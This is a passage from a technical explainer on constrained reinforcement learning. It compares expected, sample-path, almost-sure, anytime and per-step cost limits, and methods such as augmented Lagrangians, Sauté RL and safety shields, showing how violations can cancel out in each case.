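Chong and colleagues suspect that their version of the principle would not have satisfied Haviv, since one could object that a limit shouldn't depend on what might have happened but didn't. How serious this objection is depends on what the limit is for. If the bad states release a pollutant and the limit caps emissions across many runs, it makes sense to be stricter in chain 3 because chain 1 pollutes so much. This makes much less sense if the limit is meant to protect whoever a particular run affects.

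### Requiring every run to meet the limit

Haviv proposed dropping the expectation and requiring each run to meet the limit with probability one. Ross and Varadarajan (1989) had already studied this requirement, an almost-sure constraint on the long-run average cost, in *Markov Decision Processes with Sample Path Constraints*. They called it a sample-path constraint and found that it is equivalent to the expected limit for some classes of problem, but that in many others the two permit different policies and have different optimal ones.

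Under a sample-path constraint, good runs can't offset bad ones. In the lottery example, a winner may no longer squander the money, because other outcomes can't make up for time spent broke after a win. The person's choice after each outcome depends only on what can still happen from there, so Bellman's principle holds again.

A sample-path constraint need not make good policies harder to describe. Ross and Varadarajan showed in 1989 that if at least one policy meets the constraint, some stationary policy comes as close as desired to the best possible reward. Their proof covered problems in which the decision-maker can get from any state to any other. *Multichain Markov Decision Processes with a Sample Path Constraint* (1991) extended the result to problems like Haviv's, in which a run can get stuck in one group of states.

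An agent with a limit on its long-run average damage doesn't need to keep count, because the average doesn't depend on any finite stretch of the run. In the left/right example, Castellano and colleagues instead limit total damage, so the agent has to remember how much it has already done. This is why the only stationary policy that never does more than 5 units of damage is always to go right.

For the same reason, a sample-path constraint on the long-run average does not limit the cost of a single severe step. A step that costs 1,000,000 raises the average by 1 over a million steps, by 0.001 over a billion, and by zero in the long-run limit. Under the budget of 20, by contrast, policy B's severe step could cost at most 20. The sample-path constraint therefore prevents offsetting between runs but leaves offsetting within a run unlimited.

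In Haviv's example, the sample-path constraint is too strict. Half of all runs enter chain 1, where the share of bad states is 0.2, and no decision can prevent it. Therefore, no policy meets a limit of 0.125 with probability one. Haviv noted this but didn't offer a solution.

Chong and colleagues suggest setting a separate limit for each chain and leaving out chain 1, because the decision at y doesn't affect whether the process enters it. Chains 2 and 3 both meet the limit of 0.125, so the decision-maker chooses b, as Haviv thought sensible. The expected share of time in bad states then rises to 0.15, above the original limit. Leaving out chain 1 is harmless here only because the process enters it purely by chance. If the decision-maker could choose to enter it, and it gave a high reward, no limit would stop them.

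## How can violations cancel out while an agent is still learning?

An agent that is still learning uses a slightly different policy in almost every episode, which allows the error cancellation described in the first section. In a simulator this matters little, because nobody gets hurt and only the final policy goes into use. But an agent that learns on real roads does damage while it learns. As Müller and colleagues point out, driving very carefully in one episode doesn't make up for crashing into a wall in the previous one.

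### Two ways to add up violations

Suppose training lasts K episodes, with one policy for each, and let V_k be the expected total cost of the policy in episode k. The excess, V_k − d, is negative if that policy is under budget. Theorists add up the excesses in two ways:

weak violation = Σ_k (V_k − d)

strong violation = Σ_k [V_k − d]+

Here [x]+, the clipped excess, equals x when x is positive and zero otherwise. Negative terms can cancel positive ones in the weak sum but not in the strong one.

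Suppose the budget is 20 and the policies alternate between expected costs of 25 and 15 for 10,000 episodes. The excess alternates between +5 and −5, so the weak violation is 0. The strong violation is 5,000 × 5 = 25,000.

The strong violation also limits how many policies can have exceeded the budget by a given amount. If it is 25,000, at most 5,000 policies can have exceeded the budget by 5 or more, because each of them adds at least 5 to the sum. A weak violation of zero does not limit how many such policies there were.

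Most theorems give the rate at which a violation grows with K. If the strong violation grows like √K, the average excess per episode shrinks like 1/√K, and the share of policies over budget by any given amount shrinks towards zero. If the strong violation grows in proportion to K, as in the example, the agent never stops violating the constraint. The weak violation can grow like √K in either case.

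The meaning of a violation result therefore depends on which sum it uses. *Model-Free, Regret-Optimal Best Policy Identification in Online CMDPs* (Zhou, Wei and Ying, 2024) proves "zero constraint violation" for its method on a certain class of problems, but defines violation as the weak sum.

Cancellation can also be deliberate. *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* describes conservative exploration, a family of methods in which the agent builds up credit by following a trusted policy and then uses that credit to try new actions.

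### Why the policy swings back and forth

Violations usually cancel out during learning because of the rule for adjusting the multiplier λ, which rises when the policy is over budget and falls when it is under. In the shortcut example, λ settled at 1.38, but only because the shortcut's cost exactly equalled the budget of 20, and with a budget of 10 it never settles.

As before, the agent takes the shortcut whenever λ is below 1.5. Suppose λ starts at 1.45 and changes by 0.01 for each unit the agent is over or under budget. The agent takes the shortcut and exceeds the budget by 10, so λ rises to 1.55. Now neither the shortcut nor the small lapses are worthwhile, so the agent does nothing harmful and is 10 under budget. λ falls back to 1.45 and the cycle starts again.

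The average cost is 10, which equals the budget. The best policy, which takes the shortcut in half of its episodes, has the same average cost. But no value of λ makes the agent prefer that policy to all others. When λ is exactly 1.5, the agent is indifferent between taking the shortcut always, never or half the time.

Zhou and colleagues describe the general problem, which is that for a fixed λ the methods they discuss produce a policy that never randomises, whereas the best policy under a constraint usually has to. They build on an older theorem that a problem with N constraints has an optimal policy that randomises in at most N combinations of state and step. With one budget, a single random decision is enough, and here that decision is whether to take the shortcut.

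Adjusting λ in smaller steps doesn't help. If λ changes by 0.001 per unit of excess cost, it alternates between 1.495 and 1.505, and the costs still alternate between 20 and 0.

In this example the agent adapts fully to each new λ. Most practical methods are primal-dual, meaning they change the policy and λ together in small steps, so the swings last for many episodes. λ keeps rising while the policy is over budget, so it peaks just as the policy gets back to the budget, and this high value makes the agent too cautious. λ then falls while the policy is under budget, so it is at its lowest when the policy reaches the budget again and the next violation begins.

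Müller and colleagues observed such swings in a small random problem with five states, five actions and five steps per episode. They made the cost conflict with the reward because otherwise the agent could easily meet the constraint and there would be no swings. The standard method kept violating the constraint for as long as they ran it. A higher learning rate made the swings faster, but changing the rate did not make them smaller.

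The rule for λ nevertheless keeps the weak violation low. Apart from the floor at zero, λ is a running total of the excesses, multiplied by 0.01 in the example. If λ starts at 0 and stays below 3, the weak violation stays below 300, however long training lasts. The floor can only make the weak violation lower than this calculation gives. The rule does not limit the strong violation in this way.

Because past policies behave well on average, many theorems are about a mixture policy, which picks one of them at random and so has an expected cost equal to their average cost. In *Augmented Lagrangian Method for Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) object that a mixture requires storing every past policy and that the policy it picks may violate the constraint badly.

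How serious this is depends on how often the agent picks a policy from the mixture. If it picks afresh for every episode, it takes the shortcut in half of them, just as the best policy does. If it picks once and keeps the result, it has an even chance of taking the shortcut every time. Lu and colleagues say that in practice people skip the mixture and deploy the last policy. Whether that policy is safe depends on the point in the swing at which training stopped.

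### Bounds without cancellation

*Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* analysed four learning methods and found that they fall into two groups. Two of the methods re-solve the whole CMDP as a linear program before every episode, using optimistic estimates of the costs and the environment. Every policy they choose meets the budget under these estimates, so it can exceed the real budget only to the extent that the estimates are wrong. These errors shrink as data accumulate, and the strong violation grows like √K.

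The other two methods are Lagrangian, which means they adjust λ. For these, Efroni and colleagues could prove a bound of order √K only on the weak violation. They believed this limitation came from how the underlying optimisation method converges and was "not an artifact of the analysis". They left open whether any Lagrangian method could do better.

The question matters because linear programs get very large and the agent has to solve one before every episode, so most practical methods are Lagrangian instead. A linear program needs at least one variable for each combination of state, action and step, so a problem with 1,000 states, 10 actions and 100 steps needs at least a million variables.

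Müller, Ramponi and colleagues (2023), in *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, partly settled the question with an augmented Lagrangian. The ordinary method fixes the penalty per unit of cost, λ, before the agent chooses its policy. The augmented version adds to λ a multiple of the policy's own excess cost, and sets the penalty to zero if the sum is negative.

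This stops the swings in the shortcut example. Suppose again that λ is 1.45 and the multiple is 0.01. If the agent takes the shortcut with probability p, its expected cost is 20p and the penalty per unit of cost is 1.45 + 0.01 × (20p − 10). The shortcut is worthwhile until this penalty reaches 1.5, which happens at p = 0.75. The expected cost is then 15, which is 5 over budget, so λ rises to 1.5. In the next episode, the penalty reaches 1.5 at p = 0.5. The expected cost is then 10, which equals the budget, so λ stops changing.

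With this method, both the strong violation and the matching measure for lost reward grow like √K. But the designer must already know a policy that stays strictly under budget, and how far under it stays. The agent follows that policy at first to gather data. The paper's example is a policy that keeps a race car on the track but may drive it arbitrarily slowly.

The method also needs a lot of computation. Because the price depends on the policy, the problem in each episode is harder than an ordinary Markov decision process, and the method approximates the solution by solving a series of ordinary ones. With the paper's settings, the bound on how many it must solve grows as the fifth power of the episode number.

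### Damping the swings

In 2024, Müller and colleagues removed the need to know a safe policy. They assume only that one exists, although the settings in their theorem depend on how far under budget that policy is. Their method gives the agent a small bonus for acting randomly, so that it responds smoothly to λ instead of switching abruptly between extremes. The method also pulls λ slightly towards zero in every episode. Together, these changes damp the swings and make the policy converge.

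However, the pull on λ keeps the policy slightly over budget, because an excess is needed to hold λ steady against it. If the pull has weight w, the remaining excess is w × λ, which is 0.15 for w = 0.1 and λ = 1.5. A smaller w reduces this excess but damps the swings more slowly. The best bound that Müller and colleagues could prove by balancing these two effects is a strong violation of order K^0.93.

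That grows almost as fast as K. Ignoring constants, it allows an average excess of about 0.38 per episode over a million episodes, compared with 0.001 for a bound of order √K. Müller and colleagues consider their theoretical settings far too pessimistic, and they chose the settings for their simulations by experiment. With those settings, the damped method had a lower strong violation than the standard one. The standard method did better on the weak measure, so a researcher who looked only at that measure would have preferred it, even though it never stopped violating the constraint.

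Zuo, Wang and He (2026), in *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs*, add a safety margin to this kind of damping. The agent trains against a budget slightly below the real one, and the margin shrinks roughly in proportion to k^(−1/6), where k is the episode number. A margin that starts at 5 falls to about 2.5 by episode 64 and 0.5 by episode one million.

Earlier methods also used margins, but their proofs only needed the sum of the margins to outweigh the sum of the errors. That isn't enough for the strong violation, because spare margin in one episode can't make up for an error in another. Zuo and colleagues choose a margin that shrinks no faster than any of the errors, including the excess left by the pull on λ. From some point on, the margin covers the error in every episode. The strong violation then stops growing, apart from logarithmic factors.

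However, the constant may be very large. The proof puts no limit on violations during an initial period of training, and the bound on the length of that period grows at least as fast as the ninth power of the number of steps per episode. The margins also reduce reward, because the agent aims below the real budget. Over K episodes, the bound on lost reward is of order K^(5/6).

| Method | Strong violation | Lost reward | Must know a safe policy? |
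|---|---|---|---|
| Linear programming (2020) | √K | √K | No |
| Augmented Lagrangian (2023) | √K | √K | Yes |
| Damping (2024) | K^0.93 | K^0.93 | No |
| Damping with shrinking margins (2026) | Near-constant | K^(5/6) | No |

Zuo and colleagues also list two 2025 methods that achieve √K on both measures without a known safe policy, but whose guarantees do not cover the final policy.

In Zuo and colleagues' experiments on random problems with 20 states, their method kept violations close to zero while two competing methods oscillated. The oscillation returned when they removed the damping, so the margin isn't enough by itself. They also multiplied the margin by 0.00001 to keep the agent from being far too cautious, so the experiments support the general idea more than the particular guarantee, which requires the full margin.

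### Guarantees for the final policy

If training converges, the designer can deploy the last policy instead of a mixture. Several recent papers count the steps until the final policy is within a target error ε of both the best safe reward and the budget.

Lu and colleagues use an augmented Lagrangian, as in the 2023 paper, but solve the problem in each round with standard policy-improvement steps. Their guarantee requires that an episode can start in any state, and it weakens sharply if some starting states are very unlikely. *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by the same group, drops this requirement. It starts from dual descent, which finds a nearly optimal policy for each λ before changing λ, and shows how much slower the method becomes if it improves the policy only once for each λ.

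The table gives the number of policy-gradient evaluations (calculations of how to improve the policy) for problems with a limited number of states and actions. The last column shows how many times more evaluations the bound requires when ε is ten times smaller.

| Method | Evaluations | Increase for a tenfold smaller error |
|---|---|---|
| Müller and colleagues, 2024 | 1/ε^10 | 10 billion |
| Lu and colleagues, augmented Lagrangian | 1/ε^6 | 1 million |
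| Lu and colleagues, one improvement per λ | 1/ε^5 | 100,000 |
| The same, from a good initial policy | 1/ε^3.5 | About 3,200 |
| Lu and colleagues, full dual descent | 1/ε^2 | 100 |

These rates measure computation, and a method can violate the constraint many times before it reaches a safe final policy. They also leave out exploration of an unknown environment. Tran, Huynh and colleagues (2026) include exploration and count episodes in *Last-Iterate Guarantees for Online Reinforcement Learning in Structured Constrained MDPs*. They calculate that the 2024 method needs on the order of 1/ε^14 episodes to reach an error of ε, so a tenfold smaller error takes 100 trillion times as many episodes. Their own analysis reduces this to 1/ε^6, or a million times as many.

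Tran and colleagues also cover problems with very many states, if a limited set of features captures their structure. The number of episodes then depends on the number of features rather than the number of states. As in most of this work, their guarantee assumes that some policy stays strictly under budget. Its accuracy depends on how well a simple class of policies can represent each update.

None of these guarantees yet covers the large neural networks that practitioners use. Lu and colleagues did test their augmented Lagrangian with neural networks on Safety-Gymnasium, where it performed about as well as established methods such as CPO. This result is encouraging for a method with some theoretical support, but it doesn't show that the theory made the trained agents safer.

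### Clipping in online convex optimisation

Researchers in a neighbouring field, online convex optimisation, had already met the same problem. In that field, a learner chooses a point x_t in each round t before it learns its loss. A constraint g(x) ≤ 0 defines the allowed points. Enforcing it in every round can take too much computation, so researchers often required only that the sum of g(x_t) over all rounds stay small.

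Yuan and Lamperski (2018), in *Online convex optimization for cumulative constraints*, clipped g(x_t) at zero and squared the result, so one excess of 5 counts as 25, while five excesses of 1 add up to 5. Over T rounds, the sum of these squares grows no faster than √T. For smooth constraints and a suitable starting point, they also show that the excess in any single round is at most of order T^(−1/6), so a long run can't contain a large violation.

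In one toy example, an older method oscillated around the boundary of the allowed region, while the clipped method followed the boundary closely. *Online Convex Optimization in Changing Environments and its Application to Resource Allocation* (2020) reports that, in a similar example, the oscillating method had a very high clipped violation but a very small unclipped one.

Clipping makes some proofs harder. Several of the strongest bounds need the Slater condition, which requires some choice that satisfies the constraint with room to spare. A clipped excess is never below zero, so no choice can satisfy the clipped constraint with room to spare. *Regret and Cumulative Constraint Violation Analysis for Online Convex Optimization* (2021) gives this as the reason an earlier result, in which the unclipped violation stays constant however long learning lasts, does not carry over to clipped violation.

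### Offsetting that the strong measure misses

In online convex optimisation, g(x_t) measures the choice the learner actually made. But in reinforcement learning, V_k already sums over steps and averages over episodes, so any offsetting between steps or between episodes of the same policy happens before clipping.

Policies B and C both have an expected total cost of 20, so their strong violation is zero however long the agent uses them. Detecting B's severe steps would require clipping the cost of each step.

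Stopping an agent from oscillating may not reduce the harm it does. In the shortcut example with a budget of 10, the oscillating agent takes the shortcut in every second episode, or 5,000 times over 10,000 episodes, and its strong violation is 50,000. An agent that has converged on the best policy takes the shortcut with probability one half in each episode, so it also takes it about 5,000 times, but its strong violation is zero.

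## Does it help to require that the budget hold in every episode?

An agent that takes the shortcut in a random half of its episodes meets a budget of 10 on average, although every episode with the shortcut costs 20. A designer who objects to this can apply the budget to each episode instead of to the average:

P(Σ c_t ≤ d) = 1.

Requiring the budget to hold in every episode is an almost-sure constraint on cumulative cost. It doesn't average over episodes, so clean episodes can't offset one that exceeds the budget. With a budget of 20, policy C fails because one in ten of its episodes has a cost of 200. Policies A and B pass because each has a cost of exactly 20 in every episode.

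Requiring the budget to hold in every episode stops an agent from offsetting a severe violation in one episode with good behaviour in another, but the agent can still offset costs between steps within an episode. When costs are non-negative and undiscounted, the only limit this places on a single step is that it cannot cost more than the whole budget.

In the shortcut example with a budget of 20, the shortcut just fits, so the best policy still takes it every time. With a budget of 10, the agent can never take it. The best policy commits ten lapses and earns 10, whereas it could earn 15 when the budget applied only on average. The stricter constraint also makes steeper scoring more useful. With squared costs and a budget of 20, the agent can never take the shortcut, whereas it could take it in one episode out of twenty when the budget applied on average.

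### Why the agent has to remember what it has spent

A policy that depends only on the current state can do as well as any other under an expected budget, but it can do much worse under an almost-sure budget. *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan and Zhu, 2023) proves the latter with a two-step example. Suppose the budget is 20. At the first step the agent incurs a cost of 20 or 0, with equal probability, whatever it does. At the second step it can do nothing or take an action that earns 30 and costs 20.

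| Policy | Average reward | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Remembers the first cost and acts only if it was 0 | 15 | Always 20 |
| Forgets the first cost and never acts | 0 | 0 or 20 |
| Forgets the first cost and acts half the time | 15 | 0, 20 or 40 |

An agent without memory can guarantee that it stays within the budget only by never acting. If the budget has to hold only on average, the agent can act half the time, but a quarter of its episodes then have a cost of 40. An agent that can remember one number earns the same reward without ever exceeding the budget, so the almost-sure constraint doesn't reduce its reward in this case.

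Castellano and colleagues prove that, in their setting, the agent needs to remember only how much of its budget is left. They add the remaining budget to the state, so the agent chooses its action based on both the current state and the remaining budget. A stationary policy on this larger state can earn as much reward as any policy that remembers the whole history, because the past affects the constraint only through the amount already spent.

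The agent also no longer needs to randomise. McMahan and Zhu show that for any randomised policy that stays within the budget, some deterministic policy also stays within it and earns at least as much. Under an expected budget of 10, by contrast, the best policy in the shortcut example had to choose at random.

Tracking the amount spent makes the problem bigger, though, because the agent needs a choice for every combination of state and amount. If costs are arbitrary decimals, almost every sequence of actions can lead to a different amount. McMahan and Zhu prove that finding the best policy is NP-hard even with one state and two actions, since it includes the knapsack problem of packing the most valuable items into a bag with a weight limit. With two separate budgets, even finding a policy that meets both is NP-hard.

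In their tests, an exact solution for 15 steps took about a minute. Rounding costs down to a coarser unit let them solve 100-step problems in about 2 seconds, but the agent could then overspend by up to 10%. A designer who can't accept overspending can lower the budget beforehand, though this loses some reward. *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (McMahan, 2024) later gave a general approximation method whose running time grows only polynomially.

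### How much budget an action needs

Knowing the remaining budget isn't enough by itself, because an action that costs nothing now may lead to a place where further costs are unavoidable. Castellano and colleagues define the minimal budget k*(s, a) as the smallest amount the agent must have left in order to take action a in state s and still be certain of staying within budget. In their model a step does either 0 or 1 unit of damage, and the minimal budget satisfies

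k*(s, a) = max over possible next states s′ of [damage on the way to s′ + min over actions a′ of k*(s′, a′)].

Damage on the way counts as 1 if there is any chance of it happening. The maximum covers the worst luck the agent could have, and the minimum assumes that the agent then makes the best choices it can.

Suppose a delivery robot at a junction can take the stairs or a corridor. The robot always does 1 unit of damage on the stairs, which lead to the exit. It does no damage in the corridor, which leads to the exit 99% of the time and to a cluttered room 1% of the time. The only way out of the room is through a doorway. The robot does 1 unit of damage getting to the doorway and another getting from there to the exit.

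Castellano and colleagues' algorithm starts with zeros and applies the recursion until nothing changes:

| Round | Doorway | Room | Corridor | Stairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

A fourth round changes nothing, so the corridor needs a budget of 2 and the stairs need 1. Starting the algorithm from zero matters because adding the same number to every entry gives another solution to the recursion. Castellano and colleagues prove that a stationary policy on the enlarged state is safe exactly when it never takes an action whose minimal budget exceeds the remaining budget.

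A robot with a budget of 1 must therefore take the stairs and do 1 unit of damage every time, while the corridor would do only 0.02 units on average. An almost-sure constraint can increase the total harm fifty-fold to avoid a rare episode that is twice as bad as taking the stairs. With a budget of 0, the robot has no permitted action, even though the corridor is almost always harmless.

The recursion depends on which outcomes are possible but not on their probabilities, so the minimal budget is easier to learn than the best policy. The agent has to observe each possible outcome once but doesn't have to estimate how often it happens. Even so, rare outcomes take a long time to find. For a problem as small as the robot's, Castellano and colleagues' bound is about 700 trials of each action to be 95% sure of having seen every outcome with a probability of at least 1%. If the room came up once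 in a million trips, the bound would be about 7 million. Until the robot has seen the room, it will conclude that the corridor needs no budget.

### Sauté RL

*Sauté RL* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022), short for "safety augmented", tracks the remaining budget in deep reinforcement learning, where neural networks replace tables of states. The method adds the remaining budget to what the agent observes and, once the budget is gone, replaces the normal reward at every step with a large penalty. Because only the environment changes, any standard learning algorithm can train on it.

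If the penalty were infinite, an optimal policy with a finite score would satisfy the almost-sure constraint exactly. In practice the penalty has to be finite, so the agent can still offset some violations in one episode with good behaviour in others. In one task, where the normal score per step lay between 0 and 1, Sootla and colleagues used a penalty of 200 per step. If an action overruns the budget in one episode out of a thousand, with ten steps still to go, the expected penalty is 0.001 × 10 × 200 = 2, so the agent still gains from the action if it is worth more than 2. Episodes over budget became rarer as the penalty rose from 0 to 100, but were more common at 10,000 and 100,000, which Sootla and colleagues attributed to numerical problems in training.

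They trained each method with five random seeds and ran most of the finished policies for 100 episodes. On a task in which the agent swings a pendulum upright, three standard algorithms modified in this way stayed within budget in every episode. CPO and the versions of the same algorithms that adjust λ all went over budget in some episodes. These tests support the method, but 100 episodes are too few to establish that the budget holds with probability one.

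The most relevant result comes from a harder task, balancing a double pendulum, which Sootla and colleagues designed so that safety and performance conflict. CPO and a method that adjusts λ both met the budget on average by favouring performance from some starting positions and safety from others. In the worst episodes, they behaved much like an agent with no constraint. This is closer to policy C's trade than Tetteh and Fleming's results are, because the agents gained performance in the high-cost episodes. The Sauté agent had the best overall results on this task.

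Sootla and colleagues also trained agents without the extra observation but kept the penalty. On the double pendulum, these agents left much of the budget unused and performed far worse, as the two-step example suggests. On the single pendulum, removing the observation made little difference. Every test episode began in nearly the same position, so the agent could presumably infer from the pendulum's current position how much of the budget it had used.

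The method was less reliable on navigation tasks from Safety Gym. A few episodes still went over budget, and in a few others the agent largely gave up on the task to stay safe. The method also does nothing to prevent violations during training, while the agent is still learning which actions exhaust the budget.

A practical advantage is that the designer can change the budget after training, since it is only the starting value of an observation. Agents trained with random budgets between 5 and 100 kept to budgets of 40 and 80 better than agents trained only with 60. Later work has applied the same bookkeeping to language models, with an update after each token.

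Brahmanage and Kumar (2026), in *Beyond Hard Constraints*, use a remaining budget to train an agent only on existing data, such as records of ship movements in the Singapore Strait. The agent rules out an action if the lowest achievable expected future cost exceeds the budget left. But their aim is to keep the expected cost within the budget, and they point out that subtracting each cost as it occurs doesn't achieve this when outcomes are random. In the corridor example, the expected cost is 0.02, so a robot with a budget of 1 may enter. If it ends up in the room, however, it has 1 unit left and needs 2, so every action is ruled out. Brahmanage and Kumar avoid such dead ends by tracking a different quantity instead of the exact amount left.

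### A budget as a moving limit on each step

It is possible to rewrite an almost-sure budget as a limit on each step, which may look like a way to stop offsetting between steps. Let w_t be the discounted budget left before step t, so that w_0 = d. A cost at step t counts as γ^t × c_t, so the agent stays within budget at that step if γ^t × c_t ≤ w_t. Dividing both sides by γ^t gives

c_t ≤ η_t, where η_t = w_t / γ^t.

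After the step, the budget left is w_t − γ^t × c_t. Dividing this by γ^(t+1) gives the next limit:

η_{t+1} = (η_t − c_t) / γ, starting from η_0 = d.

In their 2024 survey, Wachi and colleagues use this recursion to show that the discounted total stays within budget exactly when c_t ≤ η_t at every step. As printed, the sum in their lemma mistakenly leaves out the current step. The argument works only if costs are non-negative, because a negative cost could bring a total that had gone over budget back within it.

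But η_t is only the unspent budget in another form, so it is loosest for an agent that has saved. The table shows the limit for policy A and for policy B, whose severe step comes at step 60:

| Step | A, no discounting | B, no discounting | A, γ = 0.99 | B, γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 60 | 8 | 20 | 20 | 36.6 |
| 99 | 0.2 | 0 | 20 | 24.5 |

Without discounting, B still has a limit of 20 when it reaches its severe step, while A's limit has fallen to 8 even though A has never done anything severe. So the per-step form permits exactly the same offsetting as the budget.

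With discounting, unspent budget grows by about 1% a step. A's cost of 0.2 per step exactly offsets the growth on 20, so its limit stays at 20. B lets its budget grow for 60 steps, then incurs a cost of 20 at once, and still finishes with a higher limit than it started with.

The rewritten form is still useful because it lets a learning agent check its next action against a known limit, without having to predict the cost of a whole episode. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2023) treats the almost-sure budget as one case of a general problem in which the limit on each step can vary over time.

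Checking only the next action can still lead to a dead end. If the limit has fallen to 0.1 and every available action costs 0.5, the agent can't avoid breaking it. The robot with a budget of 1 faces the same danger, because entering the corridor costs nothing and so passes the check. Castellano and colleagues' minimal budget avoids this by looking ahead, but it requires knowing what can happen. Wachi, Hashimoto and colleagues instead assume that the agent can make an emergency stop, which returns it to the start before it breaks the limit. They penalise the action that made the stop necessary, so the agent learns to avoid it. Their agents committed no violations in grid worlds or Safety Gym, even during training, but such a stop isn't always available. An aircraft that is about to land, for example, can't return to the runway it left.

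### Spreading what is left over the remaining steps

In May 2026, Tomashevskiy proposed a per-step limit that does restrict saving. His Constraint Projection Safety Shield checks each action that a trained policy proposes and replaces it if its cost is too high. The basic limit is an equal share of what is left:

limit at step t = remaining budget / number of remaining steps.

(The published rule adds a very small number to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.) The shield then multiplies this by a factor of at most 1, which makes the limit stricter in dense or fast-changing traffic. If the proposed action exceeds the limit, the shield replaces it with the action that has the lowest predicted risk.

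With a budget of 20 and 100 steps, the limit starts at 0.2. Policy A spends 0.2 at every step, so it always just meets the limit. For an agent that has spent nothing, the limit rises to 0.5 at step 60, 1 at step 80, 2 at step 90 and 20 at step 99. The shield therefore blocks B's severe step unless it comes at the very end, when the agent may spend all of its remaining budget. A designer who wants a per-step limit of τ = 1 is guaranteed it up to step 80, but not in the last 19 steps.

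The drawback of this restriction is that the shield also blocks the harmless-seeming lapses, which cost 1 each, for most of the episode. An agent that needs to incur a lot of cost early on, such as a car that has to merge quickly, can't do so.

Tomashevskiy proves that the total cost stays within budget if the limits add up to no more than the budget, but they often add up to more. For an agent that never incurs a cost, they add up to about 104, against a budget of 20. The total still stays within budget because no limit exceeds what is left at the time. This guarantee depends on a substitute action with a low enough cost always being available, which the paper assumes.

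He tested the shield in four simulated driving tasks, each with four levels of change in the traffic. The same trained policy drove with and without it:

| Task | Collision rate without shield | Collision rate with shield | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merging | 0.112 | 0.012 | 89% |
| Highway | 0.086 | 0.005 | 94% |
| Intersection | 0.045 | 0.007 | 84% |
| Racetrack | 0.086 | 0.003 | 96% |
| Average | 0.082 | 0.007 | 92% |

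These are large improvements, but we can't tell how much the budget contributed, because the unshielded policy had no safety constraint and there was no comparison with a shield that used a fixed limit. Perhaps any sensible shield would have prevented most of the collisions. The gain also varied a lot between conditions. In merging traffic with the most change, the collision rate fell only from 0.025 to 0.020.

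The cost in these tests measures how close the car comes to other vehicles or the edge of the road, so the budget limits accumulated closeness. Driving too close can lead to a collision, but the collision itself adds no fixed cost. The mathematical guarantee therefore covers near misses, and the evidence about collisions comes only from the simulations.

### Budgets that the agent may never exceed

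An almost-sure budget as defined so far applies to the total at the end of the episode. McMahan and Zhu study a stricter version, the anytime constraint, under which the running total must also stay within budget after every step:

P(c_0 + … + c_t ≤ d for every t) = 1.

When costs are non-negative, requiring every episode to end within budget is equivalent to requiring the total to stay within budget at every step, because a total that has gone over never comes back down. The two requirements differ when costs can be negative. In McMahan and Zhu's example, a vehicle's cost is the fuel it uses, its budget is the capacity of its tank, and refuelling has a negative cost. If the tank holds 20 litres, the vehicle can use 15, take on 10 and then use 12, for running totals of 15, 5 and 17. If it tries to use the 12 litres before it refuels, the final total is still 17, but the vehicle runs out of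 fuel on the way.

An anytime constraint therefore stops an agent from doing harm first and making up for it later, but the agent can still earn credit first and then do harm. In the signed example from the first section, where each careful step earns a credit of 1, a budget that applies only at the end allows the severe step, with its cost of 119, at any step. Under an anytime constraint, an agent that is careful at every other step can incur a cost of at most 20 at step 0, 80 at step 60 and 119 at step 99.

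One possible remedy is to keep the running total from falling below zero, just as a fuel tank can't be filled beyond its capacity. Careful steps could then restore the budget but never add to it, and no step could cost more than 20. The agent could still do something severe each time it had restored the budget.

Keeping a running total doesn't prevent offsetting unless the penalty is designed to use it that way. In *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation*, Yu, Bae and Lee (2026) give their agent a running total of signed costs, an idea they take from Sauté RL. They replace Sauté's infinite penalty with one that is zero while the agent has a surplus of good behaviour. Once the total goes above zero, the penalty per unit rises gradually to a fixed maximum. An agent with a surplus of 50 can therefore run up 50 units of violation without penalty.

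This suits their aim of meeting a limit on long-run average cost in a run that never ends. Because the penalty is bounded, they can prove that a computationally efficient algorithm keeps both lost reward and total violation growing only like √T over T steps. But they measure total violation as a plain sum, so good steps cancel bad ones.

If costs are non-negative and the budget is zero, every step must have zero cost, so there can be no violation to offset. Policies A, B and C all fail. Applying the budget to every episode is then the same as applying it on average, because non-negative costs can average zero only if they are zero with probability one. The agent also doesn't need to keep track of its remaining budget, which is always zero. A designer can use such a budget for harms that must never happen, provided the cost is exactly zero whenever the agent behaves acceptably. A cost like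 A's 0.2 per step, which the designer never considered severe, would rule out every policy that incurs it.

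## What does a limit on every single step rule out, and what does it cost?

Researchers use two different per-step limits, and policies B and C can satisfy one of them even though both sometimes go above τ = 1. Policy A never does, so a limit that ruled out every step above τ would forbid B and C but allow A.

The expected per-step limit requires

E[c_t] ≤ τ for every step t.

The almost-sure per-step limit requires

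P(c_t ≤ τ) = 1 for every step t.

To check the expected limit at a given step, such as step 60, we average the cost of that step over all the episodes the policy could produce. If B's severe step always comes at step 60, the average is 20 and B fails. But if the severe step is equally likely to come at any of the 100 steps, B's expected cost at each step is 20/100 = 0.2, and C's is 0.1 × 200/100 = 0.2.

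| Policy, with random timing | Expected cost of each step | Highest cost that can occur |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.2 | 20 |
| C | 0.2 | 200 |

All three policies meet the expected limit, and would still meet it if the designer lowered τ to 0.2. With τ = 1, a policy could incur a cost of 100 at one random step in every episode. The environment can also make the timing random. For example, a car that takes a risk whenever a pedestrian steps out will take it at a different moment on each journey.

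Wachi and colleagues show that a limit on the expected cost of each step can be as weak as an ordinary budget on cumulative cost. If the threshold can change from step to step, a designer can set it to the budget that remains on average, and the two constraints then permit the same policies.

Only A meets the almost-sure limit, because that limit doesn't average over anything. A method's name may not reveal which limit it uses. *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a survey by Zhao, He and colleagues (2023), defines a "state-wise constrained Markov decision process" as one in which every cost in every possible episode must stay within its limit. *State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization*, by Zhao and colleagues, shares four authors with the survey but uses the same name for a problem that limits only the expected cost.

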